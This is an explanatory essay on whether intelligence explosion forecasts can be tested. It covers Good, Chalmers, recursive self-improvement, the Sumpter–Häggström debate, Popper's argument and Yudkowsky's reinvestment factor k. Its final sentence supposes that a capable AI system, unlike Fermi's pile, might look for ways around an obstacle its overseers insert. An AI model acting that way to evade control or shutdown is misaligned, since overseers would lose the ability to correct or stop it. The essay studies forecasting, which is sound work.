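# Forecasting an intelligence explosion, and whether such forecasts can be checked

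## What an intelligence explosion forecast claims, and how a forecast can be checked

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI, in which years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. Philosophers, computer scientists and research organisations have since tried to forecast whether one will happen, when it might begin and how fast it would go. They have no earlier case to generalise from, and if only the explosion itself could confirm a forecast, the confirmation would come too late to be of much use. Critics therefore ask whether anyone can test these forecasts. The answer depends largely on what a forecast claims, because some claims could be proved wrong within a few years while others are almost impossible to disprove.

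### Good's argument

The argument is short. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few sentences, which come apart into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
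4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good wrote that the fourth step followed "unquestionably". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument relies largely on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which implies that the machine designs machines better than people do. He said less about how engineers would build one. In 1962, a speaker on British television had remarked that nobody needs a machine as clever as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered, without giving a calculation, that if people could build a machine as clever as a man, it was "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

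The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) as explicit premises, so that a reader can see exactly which one an opponent has to deny. He used AI for a system of at least human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. He argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by induction. If every system in a series can build a significantly more intelligent successor, the series must eventually reach AI++.

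That induction needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He listed several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have a limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation allows only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. With those diminishing gains, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations followed. A feedback loop therefore produces an explosion only if it is strong enough, and Good's four steps include no claim about its strength.

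### Recursive self-improvement, software and chips

The loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones again, is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) say the loop starts when an AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers who made it. From then on, the AI "improves the thing that does the improving". An intelligence explosion is one possible result, but in the series with diminishing returns above, every system improves on the last and no explosion occurs.

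AI systems can improve AI in two ways. They can develop better algorithms and data, which get more out of existing chips, or they can help produce more or faster chips, which supply more compute, the processing power developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" driven by faster processors, which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and treats as logically separate from Good's argument. Suppose that human-level AI systems design processors, and that processing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured by the designers' own clock. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the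 whole infinite series ends within four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the series early. Manufacturing is also an obstacle, because each generation of processors has to be made before the next designers can run on it, and faster thinking does not by itself build the factories.

A software explosion would not have to wait for new chips to be made. Salamon and Bostrom note that designing the first AI takes research, while making another only requires copying files onto available hardware. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time someone writes it, there may already be enough hardware to run it much faster than a human thinks. Slow chip production is therefore strong evidence against an explosion that needs new chips, but hardly any evidence against a software explosion. A finding that better algorithms require ever larger experiments, and so ever more compute,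 would count most against the software version.

### From an argument to a research project

Alan Turing expected machines to overtake people before Good did. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, dates Turing's view to 1951 and finds Good already describing the explosion in 1959. According to Chalmers, academics took little notice of Good's 1965 article, and most of the later discussion took place outside universities.

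Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a larger public. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called its arrival the Singularity. Another writer had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he committed himself to dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. If no singularity were coming, he suggested, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex design work. This is a brief passage in a speculative essay, but it describes evidence that could count against his forecast before its deadline.

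Chalmers was more cautious about dates. He stipulated "within centuries" for human-level AI and "within decades" for each step after it. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

By then a small group had begun to research the question. It included Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their extended abstract of January 2011, they proposed to set out which assumptions would make an explosion plausible, what evidence supports those assumptions, and why the matter is important. They wrote that the case did not depend on any particular model of technological change or on Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years.

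Luke Muehlhauser then worked on the analysis with Salamon, and in December 2011 he posted a new draft in pieces on the web forum LessWrong, under the name lukeprog (2011), as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*. Readers went through it line by line, and one complained that the opening sentence, that humans may create human-level AI in this century, conveyed very little. The complaint was fair, since a claim that something "may" happen is very hard to get wrong. The finished draft went to peer review for an academic volume, according to Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and a preprint was online by the end of March 2012.

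The chapter *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) sets out to review the evidence for and against three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Only the first claim gives a date, and the first two are about probabilities, so no single outcome can contradict them outright. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a report on how one might study the strength of the feedback behind such an explosion.

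### Four kinds of claim

Forecasts in this literature make claims of four kinds, and each kind fails in its own way.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI systems could one day set off an intelligence explosion. | Proof, or very strong evidence, of a barrier that no design can get round, such as a ceiling on intelligence near the human level |
| Conditional | If AI systems do all the work of AI research, an intelligence explosion will follow within five years. | Five years of fully automated AI research without an explosion |
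| Size or speed | An intelligence explosion will make AI systems a thousand times more capable within 18 months. | Measured growth that falls short of a thousandfold |
| Date | An intelligence explosion will begin before 2040. | The end of 2039 without one |

Actual forecasts combine different kinds of claim. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Nobody built one by the end of the century, which counts against his date, though somewhat less than if he had been certain of it. His conditional claim, that such a machine would set off an explosion, was not tested.

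Waiting, however long, cannot refute the claim that an intelligence explosion is possible, and critics often do not dispute it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the evidence does not give anyone good grounds to expect the growth that believers predict, but he says his reasons do not make such growth physically impossible.

Exceptions can protect a conditional claim from refutation. Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to forbid the research. He kept the definition narrow because, he noted, the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were whatever prevents a singularity. His time limit also makes the claim harder to refute. On his reading of "soon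 after", AI systems more intelligent than any human could exist for ten years without an intelligence explosion, and this would not refute the claim.

Words such as "rapid" or "accelerating" rule out very few sizes or speeds of growth. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. All three curves get steeper with time, but only the last resembles what people mean by an explosion.

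A forecast that gives a number also needs a unit. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure, so he restricts it to measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence. Some recent writers count in years of ordinary progress instead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) opens with the statement that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Because it uses "could", this is still a possibility claim. If it used "will" and came with a way to measure a century's worth of progress, observers could find it false.

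### Ways of checking a forecast

A direct check compares a forecast with the actual outcome. A forecast that gives a date can be checked once that date passes. Vinge's latest date, for example, is the end of 2030. A conditional forecast is a statement of what will follow if a named condition holds. It fails only if the condition is met and the predicted result does not follow, so it can't be checked directly until the condition is met.

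An indirect check tests a forecast's premises, model or intermediate predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Vinge's levelling hardware curves would have been such a check. As evidence on one premise, the proportionality thesis, Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law survived only because firms used vastly more labour and capital. If each improvement requires more research than the last, the thesis is doubtful. But the finding does not settle the matter, because in an intelligence explosion each improvement would also increase the supply of research labour, which might grow faster than the problems get harder.

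A hindcast runs a model on past conditions to see whether it reproduces what happened. Passing is some evidence for a model, but less than it may seem. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically, meaning along a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A hyperbolic model would have reproduced that period well. Thorstad recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published such a model in 1960, in which population would become infinite by 2026 if this kind of growth continued. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

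Few indirect checks refute anything outright. They make a hypothesis more or less probable, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis H is true divided by the probability that it is false. After an observation E:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

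The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the Bayes factor, how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Good argued that every practical inference should take into account both the prior probability and the "weight of evidence", his term for the logarithm of the Bayes factor. He recalled that very few statisticians seemed to agree with him in 1950.

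Suppose a researcher gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that fully automated AI research would set off an explosion. An experiment then gives a result that she thinks had a 60% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio of these chances, called the Bayes factor, is 3, so her odds rise to 3 to 4 and her probability to about 43%. A sceptic who accepts the same factor but started at one in a thousand ends at about 0.3%, so the two still disagree widely even though they interpret the experiment the same way. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence amounts to a low prior like the sceptic's. A result that is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false has a Bayes factor of 1 and should change neither person's probability, however striking it looks. A useful check therefore needs a result that is more likely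 in one case than in the other.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how useful it is for forecasting an event that has never happened. Some hold that a forecast is not science if nobody can compare it with outcomes, however careful its reasoning. Others reply that researchers can test its premises and intermediate predictions, which can fail long before the event. A third group maintains that preparation cannot wait for a test, since the explosion itself might be the first direct check.

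## The view that such forecasts are not science

In October 2013 Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University, invited his sceptical colleague David Sumpter to explain on Häggström's blog why talk of an intelligence explosion left him so unimpressed. Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, had read Luke Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a few of Nick Bostrom's articles, and work by Marcus Hutter, who was trying to define general intelligence mathematically. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) found no logical error in Muehlhauser's or Bostrom's arguments. He objected that they had no connection to anything anyone had observed, and he called forecasts without that connection "nonsense".

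### The chariot and the bomber

Sumpter asks the reader to imagine living in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time. The observer speculates that some other power might replace the horses, and that tracks might cover the planet and carry people at twenty times running speed. Chariots might even fly to the next town and drop bombs, one of which could destroy a whole city. His neighbours tell him that this is nonsense and that he should get on with the harvest. So he builds a four-wheeled waggon to bring in the crops and, in Sumpter's telling, advances science.

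Sumpter deliberately wrote the story so that the observer got the future more or less right. He cares whether seeing a chariot gave the observer enough information to expect bombers, and thinks it irrelevant that they eventually came. He calls the bomber forecast M1. M2 is the modest idea that people who can build a two-wheeled chariot can build a four-wheeled one. Given the data, M2 is so much more probable than M1 that Sumpter feels entitled to call M1 nonsense.

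The observer would have seen the same chariot whether his descendants would go on to build bombers or never get beyond carts. The Bayes factor between those two futures is therefore close to 1, so any confidence he has that they will build bombers comes from what he believed before he saw the chariot.

Sumpter adds that a fair comparison has to average over everything uncertain in a model. If θ stands for the model's unknown quantities, the probability it gives to the data D is

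$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\, P(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

When there is plenty of data, only a few values of θ fit well, so the model's forecasts narrow. Nearly every value fits if the only data is one chariot, and the forecast then depends on P(θ | M), the modeller's initial assumption about θ. This is why Sumpter says that M1 can only do well with "an unacceptable prior".

A forecaster with no data on the strength of the feedback in AI research has the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion follows if the strength is above 1. Someone who considers every value between 0 and 2 equally likely gets a probability of 50%. Extending the range to 10 raises the probability to 90%, and stopping it at 1.1 lowers it to 9%. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the differences come from the choice of range and not from any evidence about AI.

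### A loop between model, prediction and data

Sumpter's criterion for science is that scientists repeatedly make a model, derive predictions, test them against data and revise the model. He does not mind whether they call themselves Bayesians, frequentists or followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, as long as they do this. He rejects the belief that model-making alone can answer questions about a distant future on which there is no data. He accuses Hutter of trying to deduce the properties of a general AI by choosing the right formalism. He complains that Muehlhauser lists some weaknesses of human reasoning, notes that computers are good at searching, and concludes that humanity is at a crucial moment in the Earth's history.

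Sumpter also listed some forecasts he considered more probable. A person-sized robot might walk for two minutes without falling over in a small gust of wind, or a mathematical model might predict short-term changes in the economy. He noticed that engineers and scientists were already working on these questions, and he did not think this was a coincidence. A robot builder can see at once when the robot falls over, and can change the design.

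Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He took Sumpter to be claiming both that the subject was unscientific and that an explosion was very unlikely. In the comments, Sumpter denied making the second claim. He had written that he did not know whether the hypothesis was true, and his point was that discussing it made no sense given the current data. With that clarification, his argument applies as much to a sceptic who confidently gives an explosion a 1% chance as to an enthusiast who says 90%, if neither can show where the number came from.

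He also explained that he used "nonsense" for hypotheses below a threshold of empirical support. A funding body with limited money has to set such a threshold, and he thought it should also refuse experiments whose outcome is already predictable. He placed an intelligence explosion below the threshold but called it unscientific "at present", which leaves open that better data could lift it above.

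Much of the confusion came from the word "model". Sumpter uses it to mean the understanding of a process that lets someone attach a probability to a hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. He has such a model for walking robots. Because he can study earlier designs and how well they performed, he can predict how long next year's robot will stay upright, but he cannot use the model to predict whether a robot will one day be completely autonomous. He did not know where to begin modelling an intelligence explosion. He could start from bio-engineering, from extrapolating Moore's law, or from the algorithms that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but each choice would bring in many parameters he could not estimate. He would end up with many plausible models, some of which predict an explosion and some of which do not.

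Sumpter's other complaint was that the texts he had read contained far more theory than data. He suggested comparing the balance of data and theory in *On the Origin of Species* with the balance in an article on the intelligence explosion. Charles Darwin had sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched his tree of life. Häggström had recommended Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 report as the best data-informed work in the area, but Sumpter called it a prime example of the imbalance. He also rejected the idea that data on intelligence was scarce. Brain scans, genetics, studies of behaviour and learning algorithms supply huge amounts of it, but anyone who looks closely finds many small unanswered questions, and he thinks the science is in those questions.

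The page count is a crude test of quality. General relativity, which Sumpter lists among the great achievements of model-building, would probably do badly on it. He also admitted that he had not read much of the literature, and he reported as his own "empirical observation" that computer science was in crisis over its lack of progress in this area. That remark looks wrong now, since the 2010s turned out to be a boom decade for AI. But his argument does not depend on it, because a sceptic can misjudge the direction of a field and still be right that nobody had a model that could forecast it.

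Häggström replied that there was data, including Moore's law and the fact that evolution had produced intelligence at least once. He also argued that scientists may deduce untested conclusions from tested premises. By the end he suspected that they differed mainly over how much a science may rely on deduction rather than observation, and that he would accept more deduction because so much was at stake.

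### Detailed stories and coarse claims

The bomber forecast has a weakness that not every long-range forecast shares. It is a string of details, and a story is only true if all its details are. Take a story with ten details, each independent of the others and each with a 50% chance of being right:

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

The claim that faster vehicles will come, by contrast, becomes more probable with each additional route, because better horses, rails or engines would each make it true. If ten independent routes each have only a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

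Both calculations assume that the details are independent, which is rarely realistic. For example, once people can fly, they are much more likely to drop things on their enemies. If each of the ten details has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 35%. Counting details therefore does not settle how likely a forecast is, because that depends on how probable each detail is given the ones before it.

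Each detail added to a forecast makes the whole less likely to come true, and some forecasts specify a mechanism, a date and what happens afterward. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of disputes about AI's long-term effects, describes several. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in a Singularity in the mid-2040s. He predicts that intelligence will then spread from Earth and saturate the universe, rearranging matter and energy into the best possible computer. The historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended his law of acceleration to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

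Good's conditional claim is much less exposed, because he did not specify how the ultraintelligent machine would work. Muehlhauser (2012) defended a similarly coarse claim against the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whose formalisation of self-improvement required each new program to solve efficiently a whole class of very hard mathematical problems. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Chalmers's three-premise argument is somewhere in between. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 51% chance.

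A coarse claim can still be improbable. There may be many routes to AI systems that do AI research, but each leads to an explosion only if the feedback is strong enough. If the chance of that is 10%, no number of extra routes can raise the probability of an explosion above 10%. Faster vehicles had no such common obstacle. The conjunction argument therefore gives good reason to reject the elaborate stories but has little bearing on the central claim, whose probability nobody has yet found a way to calculate.

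### The half marathon

Häggström's best-known reply is that one outcome can be much harder to achieve than another without being much less probable. He thought Sumpter had inferred that an intelligence explosion is much less probable than a walking robot because it is much harder to achieve. As a counterexample, he used the Göteborgsvarvet half marathon, which he had entered 16 times and finished every time. The full race is 21,097.5 metres, more than forty times as long as its first 500 metres, yet he put his chance of completing the next race at about 0.97 and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at about 0.995.

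Sumpter answered that he has a good model for runners. It has worked for Häggström and many people like him, and it gives sensible predictions for any distance from 500 metres to a full marathon, so it gives a high probability to both tasks. He saw no comparable model for an intelligence explosion.

Häggström's example refutes the step from "much harder" to "much less probable". But the 0.97 comes from sixteen finished races, and a person who had never seen anyone run would have no grounds for choosing 0.97 over 0.03. One reader of the blog offered a different case in Häggström's support. He wrote that someone in 1919 could have pointed out that the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard struggled to make his rockets fly straight for ten metres, and concluded that a flight to the moon was extremely improbable. The reader added that he could not see how anyone in 1919 could have judged whether a moon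 flight fifty years later was likely. That is a good answer to someone who calls the flight improbable, but it is closer to a concession to Sumpter, who says that nobody could attach a sensible probability to it at all.

Häggström's better point was that Sumpter's failure to think of a promising way to study the question does not show that nobody else could. The view therefore depends on the state of the research, and a model that made successful predictions about AI progress would weaken it considerably. The two men's views have not converged since. In an Uppsala University interview, *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium* (2018), Sumpter called reports of what algorithms can achieve "rather exaggerated". In 2013 Häggström was agnostic about an intelligence explosion, but his *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (2025) calls the handling of AI the largest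 and most urgent of the great questions facing humanity.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's argument is more ambitious, because more data would not answer it. He is famous for holding that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, a standard that critics consider too strict. Imre Lakatos, for example, pointed out that if astronomers had failed to find Neptune where Newton's theory placed it, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt before they gave up Newton. The argument against long-range forecasting is a separate one. It appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published in 1957, and its core has three steps:

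1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper considered the second step decisive and nearly self-evident, since people cannot anticipate today what they will only know tomorrow. He published a full proof in 1982. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper said the technique came from Alan Turing, in a personal communication of about 1950.

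This argument seems to apply especially well to an intelligence explosion. New knowledge influences most historical events from the outside, but an intelligence explosion would largely consist of new knowledge about how to build AI.

Popper's argument still allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered these conditional predictions typical of science and distinguished them from unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so successful prophecies about eclipses give no reason to expect successful prophecies about revolutions. By this distinction, a forecast that an explosion will begin before 2040 is a prophecy, while a forecast that one will follow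 if AI systems do all the work of AI research has the form Popper permits, although he would also want a scientific law connecting the condition to the result.

Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* uses Popper's argument to criticize longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, and often more than anything else. Masrani relies heavily on Popper's distinction between laws and trends. A law of nature holds everywhere and always, so it can support a prediction about the distant future, and he thinks climate forecasts are legitimate for this reason. A trend, such as Moore's law despite its name, can stop. If a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, nobody should expect them to be fifty feet tall at age fifty. Masrani thinks forecasters of superintelligence make this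 mistake when they treat each new language model as one more step toward an inevitable superintelligence.

Masrani does not reject all forecasting. He writes that people may extrapolate a trend, but not arbitrarily far, and he considers it reasonable to predict that the sun will not explode tomorrow. But he calls the claim that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" "completely nonsensical". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.) That verdict goes further than Popper's argument allows, because the argument undermines confident denials as much as confident forecasts. If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can rule out that the knowledge needed for AGI will arrive within fifty years, and a trend may speed up as well as stop. Masrani also gives no rule for how far a trend may be extended, so his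 warning has little force against someone who extends one by two years and then checks the result.

### Foreseeing the result without the discovery

Masrani illustrates Popper's second step with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In the Stone Age, a man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept.

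Television is the usual counterexample. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* recalls that some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. This single success, picked out afterwards, shows that such foresight is possible but not how often it works.

The same article objects more directly that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but this does not show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, students cannot know the answers to questions they do not know the answers to, but this does not show that their exam contains any such questions. The article still treats it as likely that unforeseen discoveries will influence history, as they always have. But that is a generalisation from experience,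 and some past inventions, such as television, were foreseen.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, treats predictability as a matter of degree. The future is predictable to the extent that someone can rule out even one scenario, or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another. The distant future need not be less predictable than the near future. A traveller's location one hour into a journey may be hard to predict, while after five hours she will predictably be at her destination. Bostrom suggests technology may be similar. He conjectures that as long as research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain, by one route or another, every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He admits this could be false, for instance if some technology is physically possible but too difficult ever to develop.

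These replies only partly defend forecasts of an intelligence explosion. MacIntyre's argument fails against the basic idea, because the concept of a machine that designs better machines has existed since Good, and only the methods are missing. Bostrom's conjecture supports the claim that such machines will eventually be built if they are possible, but it doesn't tell us when or how quickly they would improve, and an explosion is by definition fast. Popper's argument is strongest on the question of speed, because whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

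One way round this is to forecast the rate of discovery, which can be regular even when the content is a surprise. Economists measured the productivity of semiconductor research, for example, without having to know what the next chip would look like. But a regular rate is a trend, so Masrani's objection applies again, and the forecaster has to explain why this trend should continue once machines take over the research.

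### A dispute about history

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, doubt that technical expertise can settle such questions. They ask whether AGI will transform society, which is a broader question than whether there will be an intelligence explosion. They trace the disagreement to different beliefs about history and technological change, and they divide the views into two camps, transformationalists and sceptics, each with a strong and a weak form.

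| Position | What its holders believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, if certain conditions hold | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | Long-range models are worth building, but the transformationalists use the wrong ones | Theodore Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or they deserve little priority | Margaret Boden |

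Sumpter can be grouped with Boden, a philosopher of AI. Modis, who studies growth curves, differs from them because he makes a rival forecast, which can be wrong just as Kurzweil's can. He argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still increasing. Modis had called his figure notional, but the result shows that a forecast of levelling off needs evidence just as a forecast of explosive growth does.

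According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, over what time frame it is appropriate to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They maintain that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proven, and that surveys of experts do not solve the problem. In 2014 Bostrom relied on surveys instead of Kurzweil's extrapolations, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. The respondents may well have already held the beliefs that the survey was meant to test.

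Fisher and Severini's claim about proof is true but weaker than it sounds, since scientists usually work with evidence that falls short of proof. On the third question, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and they call the wider productivity slowdown concerning for the transformationalists. If a measurement can count against one side, the question is at least partly empirical. Their account of what believers must defend also fits Kurzweil better than Good. They say that anyone who expects AGI soon has to argue that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology in general continues to grow exponentially. Good's argument depends on neither assumption, because he expected a break with history, and a software explosion could begin in AI research while most other technology advanced at its usual pace.

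Fisher and Severini would still like historians, philosophers and political theorists to study the subject, and they blame universities for leaving it to the technology industry. They also warn that belief in AGI can help to bring it about, because states and companies that think it inevitable will race to build it first. That would complicate even a direct check, since a forecast that comes true partly because people acted on it is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

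## The view that a forecast can be tested through its premises

Häggström accepted Sumpter's description of science as a loop of models, predictions and data, but he denied that a hypothesis has to go through the loop as a whole. His example was the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100. Nobody could check this directly in 2013, but Häggström argued that it could be scientific if it followed deductively from premises that researchers can test.

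### Deduction from tested parts

Häggström's example is the prediction that a newborn baby immersed head to toe in fuming nitric acid for 30 minutes will not survive. As far as he knows, nobody has ever tested this, but the evidence for it is overwhelming because it follows from well-established results in chemistry and human physiology. He defends climate forecasts in the same way, though he concedes that they are incomparably better supported than forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

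Häggström's list of data included Moore's law, the evolution of intelligence, and the growing body of research on biases in human thinking, the last of which Sumpter had dismissed as irrelevant. These biases are relevant because a badly designed human mind would leave AI systems plenty of room to do better. Häggström wrote that no single item implies an intelligence explosion, but that each contributes to the theory and is open to revision.

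A reader of the blog objected that physical limits eventually stop every kind of runaway growth. Häggström answered that all serious thinkers in the area accept this, but that whether growth would flatten out before or after AI systems become vastly more capable than people is an open problem.

Sumpter was not persuaded, and told Häggström that the burden of providing data was on him. Häggström asked what he meant by data, saying there were plenty of facts that could inform a model but no proof that an intelligence explosion was possible and likely. Sumpter replied that he only wanted facts to build a model on, and that he would tell his own doctoral students to get those right first.

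Häggström closed by suggesting that, given the stakes, he tolerated more deduction than Sumpter did. The importance of a question is a good reason to work on it, but it does not make a weak inference stronger. The nitric acid example also suggests that the amount of deduction is not the real difficulty, since that prediction is almost pure deduction and Sumpter agreed that the outcome was highly predictable. The prediction is safe because its premises already cover the case. Chemists know what the acid does to living tissue, including a baby's. Moore's law and the evolution of intelligence do not cover AI systems that design AI systems, so a forecaster needs a further premise about how strongly each improvement feeds into the next to get from these facts to an explosion. Häggström knew this, and told Sumpter that a key part of the problem was the size of a number that Yudkowsky (2013), in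 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls k.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky made the missing premise the subject of a research programme. He uses the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for how much additional ability an AI system gains, and can reinvest, when it uses its abilities to improve AI. He introduces the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in December 1942.

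A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, suppose that each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, one initial improvement yields a finite total:

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

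At k = 0.9 the total is 10, including the initial improvement. At k = 1.1 the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth generation after the first is about 117 times as large as the first (1.1⁵⁰).

| k | Size of the fiftieth generation after the first | Total by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | just under 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 117 | about 1,280 |

A forecaster who can only say that k is between 0.9 and 1.1 therefore does not know whether the process will die out or keep growing until something stops it.

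Even a k above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because k measures growth per generation, not per day. At k = 1.1, generations grow a thousandfold in 73 steps, which takes about ten weeks if each step takes a day and 73 years if each takes a year. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had produced a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

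Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. Building a new chip factory is slow, while rewriting code or renting existing computers is fast. He expects the first AI system with sustainable returns to be "prompt critical", meaning that it could reinvest its gains without first building factories. This is a software explosion, with some extra hardware if the system can get it. He does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, and he points out one difference. Fermi's pile could not resist when his team inserted a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas a capable AI system might look for ways around an obstacle.

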